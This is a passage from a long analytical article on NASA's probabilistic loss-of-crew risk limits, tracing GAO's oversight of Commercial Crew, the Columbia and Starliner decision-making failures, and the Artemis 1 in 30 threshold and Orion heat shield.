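GAO warned that NASA's offices could reach opposite conclusions about the same vehicle. The program might find that neither company met 1 in 270 while the agency found that both met 1 in 150. This could easily happen because the agency used a looser threshold and gave credit for operations.

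In GAO's other example, Boeing might meet 1 in 270 under the old debris model and then fail 1 in 150 under the new one. This is possible but would take a very large increase in the estimated debris risk. If debris accounted for half the risk of a capsule exactly at 1 in 270, the new model would have to raise the debris estimate about 2.6-fold, even after credit for inspection.

Some of these differences were defensible because the offices were answering different questions. NASA could reasonably judge whether a company had delivered the design it promised by using the debris model the company had designed for, but it needed the newest model and all the measures that would protect astronauts to decide whether they should fly. However, NASA had not documented which result would count if the results differed, and an official who wanted a particular answer could have chosen a calculation that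 produced it.

The consequences of missing each limit also differed. Under NASA's safety memorandum of May 2011, breaching the 1 in 150 threshold would start a termination review of the whole program. But the program manager repeatedly told GAO that loss of crew was best used as a design tool, and agency officials said NASA had never before used the metric as a safety threshold.

The program's chief safety officer also had conflicting roles. The same person managed the program's safety work and served as its safety technical authority, the independent official who was supposed to oversee that work. GAO recommended splitting the jobs, and NASA approved a policy to do so in July 2018.

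### NASA's answer to GAO

GAO recommended that NASA's head of safety, head of human exploration, program manager and contracting officer jointly decide and document, before certification, how the agency would determine its tolerance for loss of crew. NASA partially agreed, replying that the program was ultimately accountable for ensuring that the companies' systems met the 1 in 270 requirement.

GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented. According to its closing record, the program determined the risk tolerance for Boeing's system in August 2019 and for SpaceX's in March 2020, and documented that each company had met the loss-of-crew requirement in its contract.

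This settled who was responsible for the limit, but it does not show that the two capsules were equally safe, or even that NASA assessed them the same way. In 2018, NASA's contracting officer said the two contracts used different debris models. The closing record does not include the estimates or models behind the 2019 and 2020 decisions.

GAO also recommended that NASA write down what it had learned from using loss of crew as a threshold. NASA agreed but had not done so by August 2025, when officials said they would wait until after Boeing's certification review. They expected to hold that review in early 2026, nearly eight years after GAO made the recommendation. Programs that set loss-of-crew limits in the meantime did so without a written record of those lessons.

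### Shielding and parachute tests

The best evidence that the requirement improved safety is the work NASA and the companies did on debris and parachutes. Program officials told GAO that both companies added debris shielding to improve their loss-of-crew estimates. NASA and the companies also studied how much debris damage the capsules could tolerate.

By April 2018, NASA had funded about $27 million of additional parachute testing at Boeing and $34 million at SpaceX. It paid for the tests under a part of the contracts reserved for special studies, which excludes work needed to meet the certification requirements, so the companies did not formally need the tests to be certified. NASA funded them because the parachutes were a large source of risk, which is consistent with treating the 1 in 270 requirement as a target.

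The risk estimate was particularly useful for the parachutes because NASA's failure-tolerance rules were more lenient for them. During the return to Earth, NASA requires guidance and control to tolerate either two failures, or one failure with a backup of a different kind. Parachutes are exempt from this rule and need to tolerate only one or more failures, so engineers who checked only the rules would have had less reason to keep working on them.

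Parachute tests can lower the estimated risk even if nobody changes the parachute. For example, if analysts estimate a parachute system's median failure probability at around 1 in 2,000, with an error factor of 10, the mean is about 1 in 750. If successful tests reduce the error factor to 3 and the median stays the same, the mean falls to 1 in 1,600.

That is a gain in knowledge, and bad test results would have raised the estimate. Adding a shield, however, makes the capsule itself safer. Readers can't tell from the published P(LOC) how much of a fall came from physical changes like this rather than from better knowledge.

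PRA also influenced how NASA and the companies planned to operate the vehicles. The panel said PRA had informed the inspections in orbit and the launch rules on weather in areas where a capsule might come down after an abort.

Another important safety improvement followed the 2016 launch pad explosion of a Falcon 9, the rocket that launches Crew Dragon. SpaceX's investigators found several credible causes, all involving liquid oxygen that became trapped between the liner and outer wrapping of a helium tank and then ignited. SpaceX redesigned the tank for crewed flights, and NASA began a test program to learn how the new one behaved.

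ASAP called an adequate understanding of these tanks "absolutely essential" before NASA could certify the system, and it did not offer a probability as a substitute. The tanks were not among the main risks ASAP listed from the PRA, perhaps partly because an escape system could save the crew from an exploding rocket. Still, a program that worked only on the largest risks in the PRA might have given the tanks too little attention.

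### Was it right to count inspections?

Inspection can save a crew, as it may have done for Shenzhou-20. An estimate that left out inspection would overstate the danger and be the wrong basis for deciding whether to fly.

How much damage inspection must find depends on where the risk lies. A capsule that just meets both of its limits, 1 in 500 for ascent and entry and 1 in 200 overall, has a 1 in 333 risk of losing the crew in orbit. Operations must remove about 43% of that orbital risk to bring the mission to 1 in 270. If debris causes nearly all of the orbital risk and a rescue works 98% of the time, inspection has to find about 44% of the damage that would otherwise kill the crew.

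That seems achievable for surfaces the cameras can see. It is more doubtful for a Dragon's main heat shield because the trunk hides most of it, although the trunk may also protect that area enough to keep its share of the risk small. The credit for inspection should be based on a map of where dangerous damage is likely and what the cameras can see there, not on the amount needed to get from 1 in 200 to 1 in 270.

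Inspection does little to protect a crew that finds serious damage and has no other way home. In 2024, NASA had no spacecraft ready to launch for a rescue, according to its inspector general.

On balance, counting inspections toward the requirement was sound engineering, provided that NASA performs them on every flight and can arrange a rescue. How NASA changed the requirement is harder to defend. If the contracting officer was right about the original contracts, the agency kept the figure of 1 in 270 but let the hardware meet an easier one. NASA could have avoided this suspicion by publishing estimates for each capsule with and without operations, along with the debris model used for each.

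### The margin at Demo-2

Before Demo-2, SpaceX's first flight with astronauts, in May 2020, NASA estimated P(LOC) at 1 in 276, against a limit of 1 in 270, and the probability of loss of mission at 1 in 60, against a limit of 1 in 55. Since loss of mission includes loss of crew, the estimates imply a chance of about 1 in 77 that the mission would fail but the crew would survive.

Crew Dragon's estimated P(LOC) was 2% below the 1 in 270 limit. If operations provided the full 26% reduction that NASA had allowed for, the risk from the vehicle alone was about 1 in 204, just within its limit of 1 in 200.

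The 2% margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If debris made up 35% of Crew Dragon's risk, as it did for Orion, a 7% increase in the number of dangerous particles would have put the capsule over the limit. NASA's specialists think the particle count could be wrong by a factor of two. Under a strict pass/fail rule, NASA would have accepted 1 in 276 and rejected 1 in 269, though no test or flight could distinguish them.

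Crew Dragon's estimated risk ended up close to its limit, as did those of Orion and the Altair lander under Constellation. Engineers may have stopped making improvements at that point, as two members of ASAP had feared in 2010. Analysts may also have kept refining pessimistic assumptions until the capsule passed, and then had less reason to look for optimistic ones. Or 1 in 270 may have been a good guess at what a modern capsule could achieve.

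As with Orion, a list of the safety improvements engineers rejected would help distinguish between these explanations. NASA paid for extra parachute tests that the contracts did not require, which suggests that, at least before 2020, it did not treat the limit as a stopping point.

### What the flights can confirm

NASA certified Crew Dragon in November 2020. In a notice on FedOps, a government contracting website, NASA describes it as the only certified crew transportation system and proposes to buy six more missions. Meeting the loss-of-crew requirement was not enough to show that a vehicle was ready. Boeing's capsule passed its loss-of-crew assessment more than a year before Crew Dragon was certified, but it was still uncertified in August 2025, after technical problems on its crewed test flight in 2024.

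By the end of August 2025, Crew Dragon had completed 18 crewed flights, 11 for NASA and seven private, without a fatality. That record is still shorter than the Shuttle's run of 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident.

| True risk per flight | Chance of 18 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 276 (NASA's estimate for Demo-2) | 94% |
| 1 in 150 (NASA's safety threshold) | 89% |
| 1 in 69 (four times the estimate) | 77% |
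| 1 in 12 (the Shuttle's first flight, in hindsight) | 21% |

These flights provide little evidence of whether the capsule meets the requirement or is four times as dangerous. Someone who considered risks of 1 in 276 and 1 in 69 equally likely before the flights should now put the probability of 1 in 276 at about 55%. At 95% confidence, the flights rule out only risks worse than about 1 in 7.

Even this calculation is generous, because it counts all flights equally. The private missions lasted about three weeks or less, so they provide little evidence about debris damage during a 210-day stay. They provide more evidence about launches, re-entries and parachutes.

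Engineers can learn much more from what happened during the successful flights. When Crew Dragon brought home its second regular NASA crew in November 2021, one of its four main parachutes inflated noticeably later than the others. The table counts the flight as a success because the capsule landed safely, but the late inflation is a warning to analysts estimating how often parachutes fail, as the leaking booster seals should have been before Challenger.

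## Who accepts the risk: Columbia, a 2006 Shuttle launch and Starliner

A warning such as a late parachute makes the next flight safer only if the people who understand it can reach someone with the power to stop that flight. During Columbia's last mission they couldn't, and NASA has since given independent officials a formal say in decisions about crew risk. NASA faced hard decisions under this arrangement before a Shuttle launch in July 2006 and after Boeing's Starliner capsule lost thrusters on its way to the space station in 2024.

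### What the Columbia board found

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, engineers reviewing launch film saw a large piece of foam hit the left wing. They couldn't tell how bad the damage was, so they wanted the military to photograph the orbiter in space. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, counted three requests for images. Managers turned down or dropped all of them, mostly because they regarded foam damage as something to repair between flights.

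Managers wanted to know whether the pictures were strictly necessary, which the engineers could hardly show without them. The board thought this reversed the burden of proof, because the engineers had to prove that the orbiter was unsafe when the managers should have had to show that it was safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but contributed little. Pictures might not have saved the crew, though the board thought a rescue by the orbiter Atlantis would have been risky but possible.

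The board blamed the organization as well as the individuals. According to GAO's summary of its findings, people with minority opinions had trouble getting them heard higher in the hierarchy, and some people held jobs in both the program and a NASA center, which confused the lines of responsibility. Some of the staff who were supposed to oversee the program also worked inside it and had grown too familiar with it. The safety office depended on the Shuttle program for much of its money.

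The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and approve every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Engineers could then take concerns to someone whose career did not depend on launching on time.

### Concurrence, consent and formal dissent

NASA adopted a modified version with three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. The chief engineer, the chief of safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer head them and delegate their powers to officials who work with each program.

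The program still makes the decisions. But under NASA's program management rules, a decision that leaves people exposed to a significant remaining risk needs several kinds of agreement:

| Who | What they agree to |
|---|---|
| Technical authorities | The technical case is sound and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The people exposed to the risk, or their official representative, and their supervisors | They consent to take the risk |
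| The manager responsible for the decision | To accept the risk formally, on the record |

P(LOC) does not account for whether the crew consents to the risk. Two flights with the same P(LOC) differ ethically if one crew knows about a doubtful thruster and the other doesn't. But the value of consent depends on how well informed the crew is, and an astronaut who refuses may give up a flight after years of training.

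Someone who disagrees with a decision can record the disagreement and still support the decision, or can raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent goes through these steps:

1. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They send it to the next level of management and of the technical authority, which hears the case and records a decision.
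3. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the case can go up another level, and eventually to NASA's Administrator.

The joint document is the most useful part of this procedure because managers must state an objection in terms the objector accepts, and because it separates disputes about facts from disputes about how much risk to take. However, the procedure is slow and helps only people who are willing to start it.

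### One official in two jobs

In 2018, GAO objected that the Commercial Crew Program's safety manager was also its safety technical authority. The Columbia board had similarly criticized people holding two roles. As manager, the official set priorities for safety work within the program's budget and schedule. When the program recommended a capsule for certification, the official would endorse the recommendation twice, once in each role.

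NASA officials defended the arrangement, saying that the Commercial Crew Program did not control the official's performance reviews and that the companies, not NASA, were designing the capsules. They also said that having one person do both jobs saved money, and that this person knew the details better. If a decision involving cost or schedule felt like a conflict, they said, the official would discuss it with superiors.

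The separate performance reviews were a protection, but the promise to consult superiors was a much weaker one because it relied on the official to notice the conflict. People who have spent months making a plan affordable may come to believe that it is also safe. The workload was also heavy. By March 2018, NASA had approved only 2 of the 89 Boeing submissions that needed a safety official's approval, and none of SpaceX's 89.

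NASA's safety chief admitted that the conflict was inherent in the arrangement. In 2017, GAO had found the same problem in the organization developing the Space Launch System and Orion, where it affected engineering as well as safety.

### STS-121: an overruled objection

Discovery's July 2006 mission, STS-121, was the second Shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, a year earlier, a half-kilogram piece of foam broke off a long ramp that protected pipes and cables on the external tank. NASA removed that ramp but kept the smaller ice/frost ramps, blocks of foam that stopped ice from forming on the brackets holding the pipes. These could also shed foam, but engineers did not yet have a better design they trusted.

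At the flight readiness review in June, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor did not support the launch. They wanted NASA to redesign the ice/frost ramps first, because foam from a ramp could damage the heat shield badly enough to destroy the orbiter.

Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them and gave his reasons publicly. He accepted that NASA might lose another orbiter to foam, and said he would favor ending the Shuttle program if it lost one. But he did not think the crew were in comparable danger. They would inspect the heat shield in orbit, and if they found serious damage, they could shelter on the space station until Atlantis could bring them home.

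Griffin also considered the schedule. The Shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA needed most of the remaining flights to finish the station. A delay in 2006 would put more pressure on later launches. Shuttle managers also preferred to fly without the long ramp, whose removal had changed the airflow around the tank, before making another change.

O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but did not try to stop the launch. They agreed that, because of the station, the crew could probably get home safely, so their remaining dispute with Griffin was mainly about whether to risk the orbiter.

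A safe haven can greatly reduce the risk to a crew, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that on 1 flight in 100, foam causes damage that would be fatal on re-entry. If inspection finds the damage 90% of the time and a rescue succeeds 90% of the time, the crew survives 81% of the flights with this damage, and the risk of losing them to foam falls to 1 in 526. The risk of losing the orbiter stays at about 1 in 100, unless the crew can repair it.

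One weakness of the argument is that an estimate of the danger to Discovery's crew leaves out the danger to their rescuers. The rescue crew would have launched on another Shuttle with the same kind of ramps, probably under great time pressure, because the station could support the extra people for only a few months.

Griffin's decision was still defensible. He stated his concern with the schedule openly, so critics could examine it, and he gave the objectors a full hearing himself. His concern did deserve suspicion, because the board had criticized the pressure that a station deadline had put on the Shuttle program before the Columbia accident. Discovery landed safely, but one flight can't show who was right.

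### Two hazards out of 569

ASAP was probably referring to this launch when it complained in 2006 that attention had gone to two of 569 potentially catastrophic hazards. Its recommendation, which Groen reproduces, mentions only "the most recent Shuttle launch". The panel also criticized NASA more broadly for assessing hazards with a patchwork of methods. Programs defined the categories in their risk matrices differently, people sometimes lacked confidence in the technical basis for the assessments, and managers had little guidance on which risks to accept.

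Later Shuttle estimates suggest that a debate about foam could leave out most of the risk. The full PRA put the total risk at 1 in 67 without most of the post-Columbia repairs, and the risk from ascent debris at 1 in 250, or about 27% of the total. Even if a safe haven had removed all the debris risk, the crew would still have faced a risk of about 1 in 92. STS-121 already had some of the repairs, so debris probably made up a smaller share of its risk.

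Griffin had good reason to concentrate on the foam, since officials could still do something about it and few of the other 567 hazards could be fixed quickly. But he, O'Connor and Scolese were deciding whether seven people should fly, so they also needed to know the total risk. The record of their debate contained an argument but no overall number. NASA would have the opposite problem with Starliner, for which it had recorded an overall number before the capsule had ever flown in space.

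### Starliner before its crewed test

NASA recorded in August 2019 that Starliner met its 1 in 270 requirement. That December, the uncrewed capsule failed to reach the space station on its first flight. Its software had read the wrong time from the rocket, leaving its clock about 11 hours off, so it fired its thrusters at the wrong moments and used up propellant. While it was in orbit, engineers found and corrected another software error that could have caused the discarded service module to hit the crew capsule before re-entry.

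NASA and Boeing also traced an intermittent loss of the command link to radio interference. In their joint review, they identified organizational as well as technical causes, and Boeing promised to change its engineering board and its testing.

One failed flight without a crew can't disprove a P(LOC) of 1 in 270. It is a little more informative about mission failure, for which NASA's limit was 1 in 55, because a capsule at that limit would fail on its first flight less than 2% of the time. The software errors that caused the failure are more important evidence. PRA handles such errors badly, as NASA's training material acknowledges, and the 2019 estimate evidently gave no useful warning of these.

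The Space Review's *We failed them*, an article on NASA's investigation of Starliner's later crewed flight, reports that tests before the December 2019 launch had already shown that the service module's thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022. Administrator Jared Isaacman said in 2026 that the earlier investigations had often stopped before finding the root cause, and that engineers had applied a fix or accepted the failure as unexplained.

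NASA formally accepted the thruster risk for Starliner's crewed test without resolving the heat problem. According to the investigators, the acceptance misstated how severe the risk was.

### Five failed thrusters

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days. As it approached the station, five of the service module's small maneuvering thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer move forward and had only limited control of its pitch and yaw. The crew flew it manually while controllers recovered four of the five thrusters by restarting them, and Starliner then docked.

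The investigators praised the decision to continue because backing away for another attempt, or going straight home, could have made the thruster problem worse. SpaceQ (2026) also lists helium leaks in seven of the service module's eight manifolds, the pipework that supplies the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters.

Engineers spent the summer trying to determine whether the thrusters would last through undocking and the burn that starts re-entry. Ground tests at White Sands, New Mexico, suggested that heat could deform a Teflon part and restrict the flow of oxidizer. Boeing had modeled how the thrusters would degrade on the way home and was confident that the crew could return in Starliner. NASA's engineers thought the model was too uncertain. They could not fully explain why the thrusters in orbit had regained much of their performance.

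The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) attributes NASA's discomfort to the fact that nobody could quantify the risk of further failures. A program that used P(LOC) only as a pass/fail test would have had no estimate to compare with its limit. NASA instead compared bringing the astronauts home on Starliner with having them wait for a SpaceX Dragon. The station could support them while they waited, and the parts of the test that needed a crew were already complete. On 24 August, NASA announced that Starliner would return without a crew.

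Starliner landed safely in September, but a thruster on its crew module failed during the descent, leaving only one to control the same axis. According to the investigators, losing that one too would have killed anyone aboard.

ASAP thought this confirmed that the decision was wise. It did, but for a reason that had little to do with the summer's debate. NASA had kept the crew off Starliner because of the service module's thrusters, and these got the capsule home. The thruster that failed was in a different module, and the leading theory was corrosion, not heat. Keeping the crew off had protected them from a problem that NASA had underestimated.

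### Two accounts of the same summer

ASAP's January 2025 report described the Starliner decision as an example of a strong safety culture. The investigation NASA released in February 2026 gave a much more negative account.

| | ASAP, January 2025 | Investigators and Isaacman, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | NASA demanded proof that the return was safe | Some staff felt that NASA had to prove it unsafe |
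| Dissent | Technical authorities had an appropriate voice | Overly optimistic presentations discouraged dissent |
| Senior leaders | Closely engaged | Not engaged enough |

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Several described yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". Technical teams lacked time to study the data. Mission managers published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided the crew's return. According to SpaceQ's summary, NASA and Boeing also shared data selectively, and NASA teams outside the Commercial Crew Program felt shut out of important decisions.

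The Starliner case strongly resembles Columbia, especially in where the burden of proof fell. Roberto (2026), who had earlier co-written an analysis of how organizations play down ambiguous threats, thought many of the same problems had recurred.

The investigators' account is probably the better guide to how people treated dissent, because they asked the engineers themselves. ASAP's members had watched formal events such as flight readiness reviews, where people tend to behave well. The investigators also finished their report in November 2025, before Isaacman took office, so it is unlikely to reflect any bias of his. He had some reason to be hard on his predecessors, and he had flown twice on Starliner's competitor, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

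The panel had become more critical by December 2025. Panel member Charlie Precourt said that other parts of NASA had not concurred with the Commercial Crew Program, and that many staff thought the sole aim was to find a way to bring the crew home on Starliner, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*.

Precourt's description also shows that the system kept the Commercial Crew Program from putting the astronauts back on Starliner merely because its managers and Boeing favored doing so. During Columbia's flight, a few managers could end the discussion by declining to ask for pictures. In 2024, the discussion was unpleasant and badly run, but the doubters had enough standing to keep it going until NASA chose the safer option.

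### Where formal acceptance failed

The clearest failures came before launch, when there was no emergency to focus attention. ASAP could not determine how the decision was made to waive the failure-tolerance requirement for the crew module's thrusters, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. The thruster that failed during the descent was one of these. A waiver is supposed to record who accepted the risk and why. If an oversight panel that watched the program closely could not reconstruct the reasoning, the waiver did little more than let the program proceed without meeting the requirement.

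In another case, nobody had accepted the risk because nobody knew about it. NASA required Starliner's propulsion system to be able to complete the burn that brings the capsule home even after two failures. The design had lacked this protection since early development, but engineers noticed only shortly before the 2024 launch. The flaw was therefore present in August 2019, when NASA recorded that the capsule met the 1 in 270 loss-of-crew requirement. A risk model based on the intended design would have made Starliner look safer than it was, and formally accepting the risk would not have corrected the estimate.

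Responsibility was also unclear during the flight. Data went first to a mission management team directed by Boeing and then to a NASA board, which asked for more analysis. ASAP worried that a contractor whose interests differed from NASA's could end up making decisions about risk. In a later report, quoted in another SpaceQ article, ASAP blamed much of the confusion on NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" after the docking. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation.

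NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, in February 2026. The category includes the two Shuttle accidents, but also any mishap that costs at least $2 million, and Isaacman put the cost of this one at about a hundred times that. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* reports that ambiguous rules delayed the classification by 21 months. ASAP has recommended that NASA rewrite the rules so that any event threatening a crew or spacecraft leads promptly to a declaration.

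More fundamentally, the people who accepted the risk badly wanted Starliner to succeed. NASA acknowledged that its wish for two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. The wish was reasonable, since a second capsule protects the station if the first is grounded, but it gave the Commercial Crew Program a reason to accept more risk on each flight. The investigators also found that the program had been within six months of a planned launch date for 41 months in a five-year period. That schedule left few good opportunities to reopen old questions about the thrusters.

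Separate reporting lines, which GAO had asked for in 2018, can protect an official from direct pressure by a program. They do little to counter an aim that the whole agency shares or to supply missing knowledge, and an independent official without the data can only agree or object on instinct. NASA OIG found that the agency had been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight. NASA also had a contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training but did not use that right, so it never fully analyzed the failures in those simulations.

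Formal acceptance still has uses that a P(LOC) doesn't. It lets NASA make a decision about a danger nobody can quantify, as it did in August 2024, or separate a risk to a vehicle from a risk to its crew, as Griffin did in 2006. It also makes a named person answerable for the choice. But an acceptance should lapse when the evidence behind it no longer holds. NASA could require each one to state which test result or flight anomaly would reopen it. For Starliner, a repeated thruster failure would have been an obvious candidate, and NASA would have had to reconsider the risk in 2022, two years before it put anyone aboard.

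NASA still intends to use Starliner. Its next flight will carry cargo, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly in it until 2028 because it needs further safety redesigns. That would leave about two years before the station's planned retirement. Isaacman has said no crew will board until engineers understand and correct the technical causes, Boeing fully qualifies the propulsion system, and NASA carries out the appropriate recommendations from the investigation. His conditions do not include a new loss-of-crew estimate.

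## Artemis: a 1 in 30 threshold and a flight without a published number

NASA's threshold for the first two Artemis landings is a P(LOC) of 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown, five times the 1 in 150 it allows for space station flights. The lunar figure appears in the NASA Office of Inspector General's report *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts* (IG-26-004), published on 10 March 2026. Two days later, the managers of Artemis II, the program's first crewed flight, declined to give a loss-of-crew figure for their mission.

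### How NASA divides the 1 in 30

The report also gives a threshold of 1 in 40 for lunar operations. Since 1/30 − 1/40 = 1/120, that leaves about 1 in 120 for everything else, including the launch, the journey in the Orion capsule and re-entry. Three quarters of the risk NASA will tolerate is therefore at the Moon.

The inspector general set these thresholds beside figures for older programs, but the figures measure different things.

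| Program | Figure in the report | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis landing, whole mission | 1 in 30 | Highest risk NASA will tolerate |
| Artemis landing, lunar operations | 1 in 40 | Highest risk NASA will tolerate |
| Commercial Crew, 210 days | 1 in 200 | Limit for the vehicle, before NASA counts inspections in orbit |
| Shuttle, early flights | 1 in 10 | Risk reconstructed years later |
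| Shuttle, whole program | 1 in 70 | Apparently the flight record |
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Risk the crews faced, in the report's view |

The closest comparison for the 1 in 30 Artemis threshold is the 1 in 150 figure for station flights, which isn't in the report. By that comparison, NASA tolerates five times as much risk of losing the crew on a landing.

The nine Apollo flights to the Moon are too few to confirm that 1 in 30 is a threefold improvement on Apollo's risk. All nine crews came home, which would happen 39% of the time if the risk per flight were 1 in 10 and 74% of the time if it were 1 in 30.

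Constellation's lunar lander, Altair, had a much stricter limit of 1 in 250. Part of the difference comes from how the limits are defined. Altair's was a design requirement, which NASA usually sets tighter than a threshold, and a threshold for lunar operations may also cover dangers outside the lander. Altair also never got beyond simplified models. NASA may now be more lenient, or it may have a more realistic idea of what a lander can achieve.

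NASA set the thresholds that the inspector general reported. Neither Spaceflight Now nor New Space Economy says who approved them or when. The date would be useful because NASA relaxed Orion's limit under Constellation after it knew roughly what the design could do, and the audit doesn't show whether NASA chose 1 in 40 before or after seeing estimates for Starship.

### A limit mistaken for an estimate

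Some news coverage presented the thresholds as estimates of risk. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reported that the inspector general "estimated" a 1 in 30 risk of failure on a landing mission. The inspector general's report contains no such estimate. Since analysts' estimates put Starship within both thresholds, the calculated risk should be lower than the article suggested.

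The actual risk could still be higher. If a mission's calculated risk just met the 1 in 30 threshold, and its unknown and underappreciated risk was as large relative to its known risk as on the first Shuttle flight, its actual P(LOC) would be about 1 in 9.

The thresholds also had little to do with Artemis II, which flew around the Moon without a lander.

### The briefing of 12 March

NASA held the Artemis II briefing right after a two-day flight readiness review, the meeting where officials decide whether a mission is ready to launch. Reporters repeatedly asked NASA to quantify the risk. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," replied Lori Glaze, who then led NASA's exploration systems directorate.

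John Honeycutt, chair of the mission management team, explained that the Space Launch System, the rocket that carries Orion, had flown only once, without a crew, in 2022. He said new rockets have historically failed on about half of their first flights, while a crewed program that launches regularly might have a failure rate of about 1 in 50 by its second or third flight. Artemis had gone almost three and a half years between flights, so its odds of failure were probably between the two.

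Honeycutt's other, more basic reason was doubt about how to interpret loss-of-crew and loss-of-mission figures. NASA had calculated them before, but "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality", Honeycutt said (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*). The high ranking of orbital debris was one reason for this doubt.

Honeycutt's rough figures are for whether a launch or mission goes as planned, not for P(LOC), and the two differ because a crew can survive a failed launch if the escape system works. Even so, 1 in 50 looks optimistic for a second or third flight. NASA's reconstruction of the Shuttle's history estimates the risk of losing the crew at about 1 in 10 for each of the first 25 flights, and the risk of a lesser failure must have been higher.

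### Should NASA have published a number?

Honeycutt had good reason to be cautious, since Shuttle managers had once believed a figure that was wrong by a factor of about ten thousand. NASA has also had problems with pessimistic estimates. 1517's *1 in 30 artemis greatness and risk* quotes the astronaut John Young on a formal analysis from the Apollo years that put the chance of survival on future Moon missions as low as 20%. Young recalled that George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, "never let anybody see those numbers," and the remaining crews all came home.

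The shortage of flights is a weaker reason for not publishing an estimate. Before Artemis I, when the rocket had never flown, NASA assessed a 1 in 125 chance of losing the uncrewed Orion, Wattles reports. It also estimated a 1 in 276 chance of losing the crew on Crew Dragon before that capsule had carried anyone. If the data left a wide range around the mean, NASA could have published the range.

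The doubt about what the numbers mean is a stronger objection, but it would also undermine the 1 in 40 threshold that NASA applies to landers that have never been to the Moon. If the agency can't interpret a P(LOC) for Orion, which had made one lunar flight, it can hardly interpret one for Starship. It would have been more consistent for Honeycutt to release the figure and explain that it is a poor forecast but useful for comparing designs and ranking hazards.

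NASA published no risk estimate for Artemis II, so reporters used Honeycutt's 1 in 50, which was not about crew deaths, and the inspector general's 1 in 30, which was not about Artemis II. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* described the two as consistent. A published mean with its uncertainty range and a short list of the main hazards would have been harder to misread. It would also have shown how much the unexpectedly poor condition of Orion's heat shield after Artemis I had changed analysts' view since the 1 in 125 assessment.

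The crew had access to the details. All four astronauts joined the readiness review by video from Houston, and Glaze said they listened in particular to the discussion of the heat shield.

### The heat shield

Orion's heat shield consists of 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. When Artemis I returned in December 2022, the shield had cracks and divots where charred material had broken off. NASA spent more than a year finding the cause, which EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026) summarizes. The capsule had made a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. During this maneuver, gas built up inside the Avcoat because the material was not permeable enough to let it out.

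NASA flew Artemis II with a heat shield similar to Artemis I's but dropped the skip reentry. Some critics called this inadequate. At the readiness review, Honeycutt paused so anyone with a dissenting concern could speak, and nobody did. That silence is only modestly reassuring, because overly optimistic presentations had discouraged dissent on Starliner.

The better argument for flying was that NASA had found why Orion's heat shield lost char. With Starliner's thrusters, engineers had applied fixes without establishing the root cause, and the thrusters failed again. For Orion, engineers could use the explanation to predict that the shield would lose much less char without the skip, and they could check that prediction.

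Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026, and Navy divers photographed its heat shield while it was still in the water (NASA, *Artemis II Heat Shield After Splashdown*, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the shield performed as expected. Engineers counted nine spots of char loss on its main surface, compared with 103 on Artemis I. NASA attributed the improvement to shortening the distance Orion travelled through the atmosphere. Checks around the hatch, windows and thrusters found no overheating.

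This is good evidence for NASA's explanation, though it comes from one flight on each path and with different blocks of Avcoat. It is weaker evidence about the safety margin, because a count of missing pieces doesn't show how much damage the crew could have survived. Engineers were still investigating the margin in October. They are comparing laser scans from before and after the flight to measure how much material the shield lost, and they have been cutting samples from it since August. NASA has also made the Avcoat for Artemis III more permeable rather than rely on the gentler path alone.

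### How little one safe flight proves

A single flight without a loss rules out, at 95% confidence, only a P(LOC) above 95%. Someone who thought before launch that P(LOC) was equally likely to be 1 in 120 or 1 in 10 should have put the probability of 1 in 120 at 52% after the splashdown, up from 50%. Showing with the same 95% confidence that a landing mission is no riskier than 1 in 30 would take about 89 landings without a loss, or more than four decades at two a year.

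The flight does not show that managers were right to withhold a number or that critics of the heat shield were wrong. Mistry argues in *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight*, a paper written during a NASA internship, that missions also fail when organizations believe their assumptions are more proven than they are. Success often leads to that belief, as the Shuttle's first 24 flights showed.

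As with Crew Dragon's late parachute, an analyst can learn more from what went wrong on the flight than from its safe end. Astronaut Victor Glover later said that a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. *'Cabin leak suspected'* (Dobrijevic, 2026) reports that the same warning five minutes later could have changed everything.

### Spreading out the firsts

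The largest reduction in Artemis risk in early 2026 did not come from a probability estimate. In its annual report of 25 February, ASAP objected that Artemis III, which was then supposed to land people near the Moon's south pole, had to do too many things for the first time.

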